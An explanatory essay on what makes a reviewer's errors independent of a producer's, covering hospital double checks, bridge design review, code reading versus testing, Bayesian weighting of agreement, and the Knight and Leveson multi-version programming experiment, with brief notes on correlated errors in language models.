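# Independence of judgment in oversight: what makes a reviewer's errors differ from the producer's

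## What a second check is meant to do

A second check is an examination of finished work by a person or system that did not produce it. Pharmacists recalculate each other's doses, engineering firms go over each other's bridge designs, programmers read each other's code, and one language model may now grade the output of another. These checks rest on the often unstated assumption that the checker will not go wrong in the same places as the producer. This property is usually called independence of judgment. It comes in degrees, and an organisation can pay for a second check that has very little of it.

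*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) starts with the everyday case of asking a colleague to check the arithmetic in a long calculation. The colleague's mistakes will probably differ from one's own, so if both people get the same answer, probably neither has made a mistake. Repeating the calculation oneself would be less reassuring.

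The person who did the calculation is the producer, and the colleague who checks it is the reviewer. Either could also be a team or a machine. The reviewer can fail in two ways. A miss is passing a calculation that contains an error, and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one. A false alarm wastes time and reduces goodwill, while a miss lets the error reach whoever relies on the result.

### Whose errors the reviewer misses

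Suppose a producer has done 1,000 calculations and 100 of them contain an error. A reviewer who misses 20% of those errors leaves 20 in the work. Now suppose the producer and reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned the same wrong conversion factor or read from the same badly printed table. The reviewer might then miss 60% of the errors, leaving 60 in the work. The reviewer's general ability need not have changed, and the same person might still miss only 20% of the errors in another producer's work.

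Overall accuracy, meaning the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide this completely. Add some invented false alarms to the two cases:

| | Misses 20% of errors | Misses 60% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors left in the work (of 100) | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms (of 900 correct items) | 45 | 0 |
| Right verdicts (of 1,000) | 935 | 940 |

The reviewer in the right-hand column has the better accuracy score and leaves three times as many errors.

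Real reviewers show the same reversal. Littlewood and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for faults planted in two simulated railway signalling programs, eight in each. Twenty-seven students read the code and thirty-six ran tests on it. The readers missed 43% of the faults on average and the testers 48%, so anyone choosing on general ability would pick a reader. But four of the sixteen faults involved labels that encode which way trains may run over a section of track. The readers missed 70% of those and the testers only 29%. On the other twelve faults, the readers missed 33% and the testers 55%. A tester is therefore a much better choice for checking a producer who mostly gets labels wrong, despite being worse on average. Working signal engineers had also made mistakes when writing these labels and again when checking each other's. The 70% is a rough figure because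 it comes from four faults and a student sample, but the gap is wide.

Hospital guidance has often used a single detection rate for all errors. David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column for Canadian hospital pharmacists, reprints a calculation based on research in which people found about 95% of the mistakes in others' work. If 5% of dispensed prescriptions contain an error and the second person misses 5% of those errors, 0.25% of prescriptions should reach a patient with an error. This assumes that the 5% miss rate applies to the errors these dispensers make, which may not be true. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), tabulates studies in which the detection rate varies with the kind of error. In one simulation, a double check caught every wrong vial but only 33% of wrong doses. In another, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient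 errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. If the second person caught 33% of errors instead of 95%, about 3.4% of prescriptions would reach a patient with an error, about thirteen times the original estimate.

U's column separates errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a slip in multiplication, from errors caused by the task, such as misreading a screen that barely shows the decimal point. A second person is unlikely to repeat the slip but quite likely to repeat the misreading. The distinction is useful, but the column goes too far in treating all errors that arise inside the head as independent between people. Two pharmacists who learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher will make the same error.

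### Agreement and shared error

How often two judges agree is easy to measure, since it doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it mostly reflects how accurate they are rather than how alike their errors are. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 paper on vision models, gives the example of two judges who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated. They still agree on 90.5% of items, with both right on 90.25% and both wrong on 0.25%.

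A high agreement rate can conceal many shared errors. Suppose the two judges are still 95% accurate each, but agree on 95% of items instead of 90.5%. With their accuracies fixed, agreement can rise only if they err on the same items more often. At 95% agreement, both are wrong on 2.5% of items, which is 25 shared errors in 1,000 items, compared with two or three if their errors were unrelated.

The relevant measure is therefore error correlation, the degree to which two judges go wrong on the same items beyond what their separate error rates predict. To exclude shared successes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

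### Redoing the work and inspecting it

A colleague can check a calculation by redoing it without looking at the producer's work or by reading through that work for mistakes, and these two methods catch different errors.

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, divide hospital checks more finely. A nurse who recalculates a dose or recounts the pills is generating information, while one who holds a label against a prescription is comparing information. A nurse who notices that a drug needs a different diluting fluid from the one prescribed is doing what they call a plausibility review, which draws on the nurse's own knowledge. They suggest that this distinction explains much of the gap in detection between wrong vials and wrong doses in the simulation above, because nurses could find the wrong vial by comparison but had to know what the dose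 should be to notice that it was wrong.

Independence is easiest to arrange for recalculation, because the reviewer can finish before seeing the producer's answer. In a comparison, the reviewer has to read both items, and reading the first sets up an expectation about the second. Pfeiffer and colleagues recommend weakening this expectation where possible, for example by reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. For plausibility reviews, they consider independence unimportant and ask instead for quiet and freedom from interruption. They seem to dismiss independence too quickly here, since two clinicians with the same gap in their knowledge will find the same bad order plausible.

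A checker who redoes the work still has to compare the two results, and can make a mistake there, as a case in U's column shows. A pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer. A second pharmacist recalculated the volume and also got 0.068, but when he compared his figure with the 0.68 on the screen, he misread the entry as 0.068, the number he expected.

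Redoing the work has another limit, which is that it usually starts from the producer's inputs. If the prescription records the wrong weight for the child, two perfect calculations will give the same wrong dose, and only someone who looks at the child or questions the weight will notice. *Design Control*, by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reproduces for government inspectors the US rule on nuclear plant design, which allows a plant to verify a design by reviewing it, calculating it another way or testing it. The plant's choice among these methods also affects which errors it is likely to miss.

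### Three things called independence

When an organisation describes a check as independent, it may mean any of three things.

Independence may mean that the two parties worked apart. ISMP uses the word to mean that two people check separately and neither knows what the other found. Practitioners often define it differently. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter thought separation essential, and three-quarters preferred to check together. Working apart keeps the producer's answer from influencing the reviewer, which is useful, but it doesn't remove any other influence the two share.

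In a randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses at two children's hospitals prepared simulated medications containing planted errors. A single nurse caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking separately caught 77.7%. If the second nurse had been as careful as the first and their misses had been unrelated, the pair should have caught nearly 89%. Reduced effort probably explains part of the shortfall. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair, and the second check produced no detectable improvement for them as a group.

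Language models allow a cleaner test, because two answers drawn separately from one model involve no conversation and no drop in effort. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two separate answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between two different models was 0.591. Drawing answers separately therefore left a single model's errors almost entirely shared, and even changing the model removed only part of the overlap.

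Independence may also be organisational, meaning that the reviewer has a different employer, different managers and a different source of pay. British bridge rules require more of this independence when the risk is higher. Under National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded), another engineer from the design team may check the simplest structures. More demanding structures need a separate team, which can belong to the same firm, and the most demanding need a separate organisation. The reviewer must build an analytical model without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. The two may use different methods of analysis but don't have to. They also share an agreed statement of design criteria, so both firms will rely on any bad assumption in it unless the reviewer challenges it.

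A reviewer from an outside firm can still miss a critical error if the review leaves out the part of the design that contains it. In March 2018 a partly built footbridge in Miami fell onto the road below and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* traced the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, at a joint where two members of the truss met the deck. A separate company, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design but did not detect the errors. The trade magazine ENR's *Final collapse report details Miami bridge teams failures* adds that FIGG could not use another of its own offices for the review, and that Louis Berger did not evaluate the truss's joints. Hiring a separate firm therefore did not provide an independent check of the joint where the errors were.

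The remaining meaning of independence is low error correlation, which is the aim; working apart and organisational independence are means to it. Working apart removes the chance to copy, and having a different employer can remove a motive to approve, but neither is strictly necessary. A code reader and a tester who share an office and a manager may overlap less in the errors they miss than two firms running the same analysis from the same assumptions.

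Low correlation is worth pursuing only among competent reviewers. A reviewer who approves or rejects by coin toss makes errors unrelated to the producer's, but would still leave 50 of the 100 errors in the work.

### Where a difference could come from

Anyone arranging a check has a handful of things they can vary:

- Training. People who learned from the same course or manual may have learned the same mistakes, though someone from outside the field may miss errors that any insider would catch.
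- Experience. Reviewers who have seen other kinds of failure may look in other places, and in the nurses' trial only the experienced ones gained from a second check.
- Method. The reviewer can test instead of read, or calculate by another route. Requiring two parties to use different methods, and not merely to work apart, is called forced diversity.
- Information. This covers what the reviewer sees of the producer's answer and reasoning, and also whether the reviewer has any source of facts that the producer lacked.
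- Incentives, including who pays the reviewer and what happens to a reviewer who says no.
- Model family, where the parties are language models: whether they come from one developer and share a base model or training lineage. The evidence conflicts here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports substantially more overlap between models from the same developer, while *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* could not distinguish models of one family from the rest.

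## When a second verdict counts as evidence

These differences matter only so far as they make the reviewer's verdict better evidence, and we can use probability theory to calculate how good that evidence is. Suppose an engineer, the producer, has to decide whether a bridge beam can carry a heavier load. Before anyone does any calculations, the odds are even. The engineer is right 80% of the time, both when a beam is strong enough and when it is too weak, and concludes that this one is strong enough. The probability of that verdict is 0.8 if the beam is strong enough and 0.2 if it is too weak. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by this ratio, so the odds that the beam is strong enough are now 4 to 1.

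Now a reviewer who is also right 80% of the time looks at the beam and agrees. Given the producer's verdict, this agreement multiplies the odds by the probability that the reviewer would agree if the beam is strong enough, divided by the probability that the reviewer would agree if it is too weak. If those two probabilities are equal, the agreement adds nothing, however accurate the reviewer is. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the producer's, the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, so the odds are multiplied by 4 again and rise to 16 to 1.

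Two verdicts are conditionally independent if they are unrelated once the truth is fixed. Requiring them to be unrelated without that condition would be a mistake. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that the verdicts of two even slightly reliable judges will be related, because both judges respond to the same truth.

### A reviewer who copies half the time

Suppose the reviewer copies the producer's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half. The reviewer is still right 80% of the time, because the copied verdicts are as accurate as the reviewer's own. But the reviewer now agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the beam is strong enough, and with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is too weak. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so agreement raises the odds that the beam is strong enough only from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1.

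A disagreement, however, carries as much weight as one from a fully independent reviewer, because copying never produces a disagreement and so the reviewer must have done the work. The probability of a disagreement is 0.1 if the beam is strong enough and 0.4 if it is too weak, a ratio of 1 to 4, which returns the odds to even. The possibility of copying halves both probabilities but doesn't change their ratio. An agreement could have come from honest work or copying, so its weight has to reflect both.

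Copying makes disagreements rarer. When the producer is wrong, an independent reviewer objects 80% of the time and the half-copier only 40%, so the half-copier misses 60% of the errors instead of 20%. This is the same gap as between the two reviewers of the 1,000 calculations earlier.

| Share of verdicts copied | Odds after agreement | Odds after disagreement | Producer's errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
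| None | 16 to 1 | Even | 80% |
| A quarter | 8.5 to 1 | Even | 60% |
| Half | 6 to 1 | Even | 40% |
| Nine-tenths | 4.3 to 1 | Even | 8% |
| All | 4 to 1 | Never happens | None |

If a reviewer copies the producer's verdict in a quarter of cases, their agreement loses more than half of its value as evidence. Someone who suspects a reviewer of copying should discount that reviewer's approvals heavily but still take every objection seriously.

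This advice assumes that objections come only from honest work. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who rolls a die before each exam question and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is right 80% of the time, he is right 70% of the time, and nobody can be certain in advance that the two will agree. But he agrees with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers. The same is true of a reviewer who rejects one item in six at random to look diligent, so a healthy-looking rejection rate doesn't prove that anyone is reading the work.

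### Followers and filters

Philosophers came to this question by asking whether a layperson who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. Goldman argues that numbers alone are a poor guide. A guru's followers may believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour gains no support from a fourth person who heard it from the same source as the other three. Goldman calls someone a non-discriminating reflector if they are just as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Their agreement adds no evidence for the opinion, whether that likelihood is 80% or 40%.

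On this account, agreement counts only if the layperson has some reason to think the follower would have spotted a falsehood the leader missed. Goldman describes two ways the follower could do so. The follower may reach the conclusion without going through the leader, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the follower may listen to the leader's reasons, think of objections the leader never considered, and find that those objections fail. So a reviewer can supply evidence even after reading the producer's reasoning.

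In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that the principle behind this is not true in general, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. His later book relies on what he calls meta-expertise, the ability to tell who is an expert. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a critical notice of that book, explains the idea with climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of some question from a few colleagues, they chose which colleagues to believe, and because they are good at making that choice, the choice is itself evidence. Alexandra finds this argument persuasive.

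In a related argument, Jennifer Lackey challenges the common assumption that several equally well-placed people who disagree with someone count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent (Christensen and Lackey 2013, *Introduction*). Barnett sets out her argument using an exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. If Chad checks the answer before writing it down, his agreement plainly counts for something. It still counts, though less, if he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic. If he parrots her, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. Someone who would copy anything is not Beth's equal, so the case doesn't test whether an equal's agreement counts when it depends on someone else's belief.

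Much of this dispute disappears once we apply the likelihood ratio to everyone's cases. A follower who filters is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, and so is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady and Lackey are right that real followers often filter, and Goldman's condition allows for it. The remaining question is how much evidential weight a given filter adds.

Checking an existing answer can provide substantial evidence. Barnett supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake in Beth's answer. If he also never spoils a correct answer, his agreement is twice as likely when Beth is right as when she is wrong. In the bridge example, such a reviewer's agreement would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. This is more than the half-copier's 6 to 1, even though this reviewer always starts from the producer's answer. But if Chad is known never to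 change an answer, his checking adds no evidence.

A reviewer's trust in a good source is worth much less than it appears, because it counts as evidence only once. Barnett points out that if we already know Chad has judged Beth to be reliable, we learn nothing more when he copies one of her exam answers. If he had been ill on the day of the exam, we would have just as much reason to believe her. Similarly, a reviewer who approves 500 pieces of work because the producer has a good record has given one favourable opinion of the producer, and the 500 approvals add no further evidence.

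People also filter out only the errors they can recognise. Coady claims that people are usually more justified in believing a rumour the further it has spread, because hearers drop the implausible ones. Machuca (2014), in another review of *What to Believe Now*, lists some of his reasons, including that hearers often know something about the subject and how far to trust the teller. Alexandra replies that people judge plausibility by what they already believe, so a group with a shared false belief will pass along the false rumours that fit it. He accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to improve as they circulate. In a workplace, hearers have something to lose by being wrong, several of them may hold relevant facts, and everyone knows who is unreliable. These conditions are also worth looking for in a reviewer, but none of them helps against a mistake that everyone in the office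 believes.

### The same textbook, a different employer

Suppose the reviewer and the producer learned engineering from the same textbook but work for different employers. They have never met, and the reviewer doesn't see the producer's answer. Neither follows the other, so the problem of the guru doesn't arise.

The odds can still be the same as with the half-copier when both engineers copy from a book. Suppose that on half of all questions they both apply a rule from the book, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, and that on the other half they work things out for themselves. Their agreement then gives odds of 6 to 1, and their disagreement gives even odds.

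Barnett gives an extreme example. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the way chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think both answers equally likely, because the millions amount to one application of one method, even if each of them discovered it alone. This counts against any view that people's verdicts add weight simply because they are thoughtful and uninfluenced by one another. An engineer who has carefully assessed a textbook and found it sound is not parroting anyone, but will still repeat its mistakes.

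The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume two experts' errors are unrelated unless there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often been influenced, directly or indirectly, by the same third person. Goldman's answer seems better for anyone arranging a check, since most candidate reviewers will have had much the same training as the producer.

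A reviewer who shares the textbook can still be useful. Barnett stresses that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of the people who hold them. In one of his examples, students tend to get the same problems wrong because their teacher explains some topics better than others (the same would happen if some problems were harder than others). Two of those students might be close to independent on a topic the teacher never covered. Similarly, the two engineers' agreement adds nothing on a question they both answer from the book, but gives the full 16 to 1 on any other question. The 6 to 1 applies when someone can't tell which kind of question this is. It may therefore be worth finding out which parts of the work rest on the book before deciding whether this reviewer is adequate.

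Having a different employer helps a reviewer avoid a different set of errors. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have funded more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that sponsorship affected the conclusions, but it gives some reason to prefer a reviewer whom the producer's employer doesn't pay. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole discipline, because outsiders will find them hard to see and hiring from another firm doesn't remove them. Reviewers from different firms can also share errors if they learned from the same bad textbook.

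### How much independence to ask for

A doctor who gives a second opinion may set the first doctor's diagnosis aside and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if that diagnosis affects what she privately believes. Dellsén uses this case in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* to explain how independent judgment can benefit people who rely on experts' agreement, even when it makes no individual expert more accurate.

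He proves the point by comparing two groups of experts. Each member of one group is as likely to accept a claim as the corresponding member of the other, and the groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously when it is true. If one group reaches unanimous acceptance less often overall, the difference must come from cases where the claim is false. Its agreement is therefore the stronger evidence. (The Condorcet jury theorem, a better-known result, concerns what happens as a group grows.)

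The half-copier breaks one of these conditions, because copying also makes agreement on the truth more common. If the beam is strong enough, both engineers say so 64% of the time when they are independent and 72% of the time when one is a half-copier. Dellsén shows that the conclusion still holds as long as dependence increases agreement overall by a larger factor than it increases agreement on the truth. That requirement is met here, because starting from even odds, the share of cases in which both engineers call the beam strong enough rises from 34% to 42%, a factor of about 1.24, while agreement on the truth rises by a factor of about 1.13.

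Dellsén acknowledges that independence has drawbacks, since experts who judge for themselves may agree less often and take longer to do so. In the bridge example, the independent reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of the producer's correct verdicts, while the half-copier rejects only 10%. If rejecting good work does serious harm and the producer is rarely wrong, an organisation might reasonably settle for less independence.

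A reviewer can also do better than independence. Barnett considers two people with complementary skills who hardly ever make mistakes in the same area. Suppose two engineers are each right 80% of the time and never wrong together. Both are right on 60% of questions and exactly one is right on the other 40%, so whenever they agree, they must be right. Few real pairs will come close to this, but a reviewer who is strong where the producer is weak is still better than one whose errors are merely unrelated to the producer's.

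### Repeating a test or varying it

Scientists face a similar choice between repeating a measurement and making it another way. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, results from different sources support a hypothesis more than the same number of results from one source, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis can fail. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and reports the truth, or is a randomiser and gives a positive result with a fixed probability regardless of the truth.

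Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one is a randomiser that gives a positive result 20% of the time. Starting from even odds on the hypothesis, one positive result from each of two instruments raises the odds to about 5 to 1, while two positive results from the same instrument raise them to 7.25 to 1. A randomiser would produce two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeat is good evidence that the instrument works, and if it works, the hypothesis is true. This effect depends on the instruments having a low initial chance of being reliable. If that chance were 50%, two instruments would give 36 to 1 and one instrument used twice would give 26 to 1.

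Reviewers rarely fail the way these randomisers do. A wrong rule in a textbook produces the same wrong answer every time, and the small language models described earlier repeated most of their errors when they answered twice. If a faulty instrument repeats its first result, using it again adds nothing. In the 20% example, two positives from one instrument then leave the odds at 2.25 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for positives from two instruments. Two engineers with the same book are close to this situation on any question the book answers, and their agreement is almost no evidence that the book is right.

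The model is still useful to someone choosing among reviewers of unknown quality, because the reviewer's reliability is an unknown to be estimated. Testing one such reviewer on work with planted errors may be worth more than hiring several untested ones.

### Ruling out another explanation

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He tried pollen from other plants to see whether the motion was peculiar to the first, and it moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, and when those also moved, he could dismiss the idea that a vital force was responsible. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein explained it by the movement of the liquid's molecules.

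These experiments were far from independent. Many used the same liquid, lighting and method of suspending the particles, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues from cases like this that independence can't be what makes varied evidence convincing. He rejects, among others, William Wimsatt's proposal that different methods should fail independently, so that two methods which each mislead 20% of the time would both mislead only 4% of the time. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when it can distinguish the favoured hypothesis from a rival that explains the earlier results equally well. Powdered stone provided such a test, because it should have stayed still if a vital force had moved the pollen.

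Brown's experiments do meet Goldman's weaker condition, because the stone was more likely to move if the liquid was responsible than if it wasn't. So the two accounts are compatible. The likelihood ratio measures how much a second verdict is worth, and Schupbach's account helps more in finding a reviewer whose verdict will be worth something. One lists the ways the producer could have reached this verdict even if it were false, then looks for a reviewer who would probably have disagreed in each case. The method's weakness is that it relies on the list, so if nobody suspects the textbook, nobody will look for a reviewer who learned from another one.

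Suppose the producer has declared 100 beams strong enough and is wrong about 20 of them. Eight of the errors are slips in calculation, eight come from a wrong rule in the textbook, and four come from the employer's wish to avoid an expensive repair. For simplicity, assume that a reviewer catches every error whose cause they don't share and never rejects a sound beam. The outside engineer with the same textbook catches the slips and the four errors caused by the employer's wish. The approved beams then include 80 sound ones and eight weak ones, a ratio of 10 to 1. A colleague from the producer's firm who learned from a different textbook would catch the slips and the textbook errors, leaving four weak beams and a ratio of 20 to 1. If the employer's wish had caused eight errors and the textbook four, the outside engineer would have been the better choice.

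## Estimating what two checks together will miss

Suppose an organisation removes every shared cause in the last example, so that its two reviewers learned from different textbooks, work for different firms and have never spoken. They will still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Most people who check a page of figures will notice a missing total, but few will notice two swapped digits in the middle of a long number. If both reviewers work in the same way, multiplying their miss rates will therefore almost always underestimate the share of errors that get past both.

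### Why reviewers who never speak miss the same errors

Suppose a reviewer checks work that contains 100 errors, half of them easy to find and half hard. The reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30 in all. If a second reviewer has the same miss rates and works separately, the two together will miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That comes to 13 errors, compared with the nine expected from multiplying 30% by 30%. The difference arises because 25 of the 30 errors the first reviewer leaves are hard, so the second reviewer misses 43% of them instead of 30%.

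Littlewood and colleagues describe each method of checking by its difficulty function, which gives the probability of missing each possible error. Write *a* for the probability that a check by method A misses a particular error, and *b* for the same probability under method B. If the reviewers work apart, their verdicts are conditionally independent once we fix the particular error, so the probability that both miss it is *a* × *b*. Averaging this product over all errors, with common errors counting for more, gives the share that gets past both. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

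share missed by both = (average of *a* × average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The part in brackets is the figure we would expect if the two methods were independent. The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one method to catch tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

When both reviewers use the same method, *a* and *b* are the same function and the covariance becomes its variance. In the example, the variance is 0.04, the gap between 9% and 13%. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to find, so in any realistic case repeating a method leaves more errors than independence predicts.

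Two reviewers who use different methods can together miss fewer errors than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose the second reviewer misses 50% of the errors that are easy for the first reviewer and 10% of the hard ones. This reviewer also misses 30% overall, but now only five errors get past both.

The formula assumes that the reviewers judge independently. If one of them leans towards the other's verdict, as the half-copier did, the pair will miss more than the formula predicts.

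### Reading code and running tests

The railway signalling experiment described earlier, in which students trained either to read code or to test it, provides real difficulty functions. Littlewood and colleagues estimated each planted fault's difficulty for each method as the share of readers or testers who missed it. In Program 2, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

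They used these shares to calculate what a pair would miss. The students didn't work in pairs, so the results describe two randomly chosen students working separately. "Two readers" means two different people, and one person reading the code twice would probably do worse.

| Faults left in the program | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
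| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In Program 2 the covariance is about −0.038, because readers and testers tended to struggle with different faults. Replacing the second reader with a tester cuts the share of faults missed from 25.3% to 17.9%, even though a tester working alone misses more faults than a reader working alone. In Program 1 the covariance is slightly positive, at 0.004, and the same change cuts the share less, from 23.5% to 19.9%. With only eight faults in each program, the difference between the programs may be due to which faults the experimenters happened to plant.

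Program 1 also shows that a second method can be worth adding even when its difficulties overlap with those of the first. One check of each kind always leaves fewer errors than the average of the two repeated options, unless the difficulty functions are identical, because (*a* − *b*)² is never negative and so *a* × *b* can't exceed the average of *a*² and *b*². In Program 2, the average for the repeated options is 29.1%. Someone who has no idea which of two methods is better should therefore use one of each. If two rounds of A would be exactly as good as two rounds of B, one of each beats both. Littlewood and colleagues suggest deliberately making the two options equally good, for example by giving the testers more time.

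These calculations count every error equally, but errors don't all do the same harm. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years. One can estimate harm with the same formula by weighting each error by how often it would cause a failure. The formula also leaves out false alarms, and a second reviewer will add some if either reviewer can reject the work.

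### Changing the mix of errors

A new piece of work will contain different errors, so a table of sixteen old faults isn't much use by itself. Littlewood and colleagues therefore sort the faults into the two kinds described earlier, those that involve labels and the rest, and use the readers' and testers' average miss rates for each. If a quarter of the errors involve labels, as in the experiment, one reader and one tester together should miss 0.25 × 0.704 × 0.292 + 0.75 × 0.333 × 0.546, or 18.8%, of the errors. Calculating with all sixteen faults separately gives 18.9%. A manager could therefore make a fair estimate from four miss rates and a guess at the share of errors that involve labels.

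Now suppose that half of the errors in a new program involve labels. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 19.2% for two testers and 19.4% for one of each. Two testers do slightly better, even though the covariance is still negative, because testing is now the better method on its own.

This result depends on treating all faults of one kind as equally hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that doing so makes repeated use of one method look better than it is, and here it reverses the comparison. Testers' miss rates on the faults that didn't involve labels ranged from 8% to 94%. If we use each fault's own miss rate and again give label faults half the weight, two testers together miss 23.4% of faults and one of each misses 19.5%. Two testers miss fewer only when label faults make up more than about 63% of the total. At 75%, two testers miss 16.3% and one of each misses 20.0%.

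So repeating a method can be right, but only if the producer's errors are heavily concentrated where that method is strong. The shortcut with four miss rates is safer for comparing pairs of different methods than for deciding whether to repeat one. It worked here for one reader and one tester because, within each kind of fault, the faults that readers found hard were no harder than average for testers.

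### When the reviewer redoes the work

Difficulty functions came from a debate about multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer then runs all the versions and compares their results. If two programs each failed on one input in a thousand and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

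In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why programs written by separate teams should not be expected to fail independently. In their model, the difficulty of an input is the share of all the programs a team might have written that would fail on it. For a flight control program, landing in turbulent wind shear is more difficult than level flight in calm air. Two teams that never communicate, like two reviewers who use the same method, are both more likely to make mistakes on difficult inputs, so their programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

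Assuming independence can make an estimate of joint failures about 100 times too low, as an invented example in Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review shows. A program receives five kinds of input, and the kind that makes up 99% of its use never causes a failure. A typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the example they fail together on 0.37%. The second program prevents only about a third of the failures, because nearly all of them come from two kinds of input that most programs get wrong.

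In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that must use different methods, known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, so the covariance can be negative. The formula for two checks adapts theirs.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor and report 241 yes-or-no results along the way. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random test cases and compared the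 results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programs came from two universities 3,000 miles apart, but in a preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common appeared at both. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been unrelated, the two programs would probably not have failed even one test in common.

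Some of these shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same 231.

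The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest. Asking several people this question could be an easy way to find where a second check is likely to be weak. It would miss some weak spots, since someone who forgets a case may not have found the task hard.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which is one side's account but quotes the critics' objections directly.

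The critics argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual and 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers had also done their own testing, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. The corresponding figure in one of Kelly's experiments was 27%, although his test cases may have been unusually hard. Knight and Leveson also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggested that this happens because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

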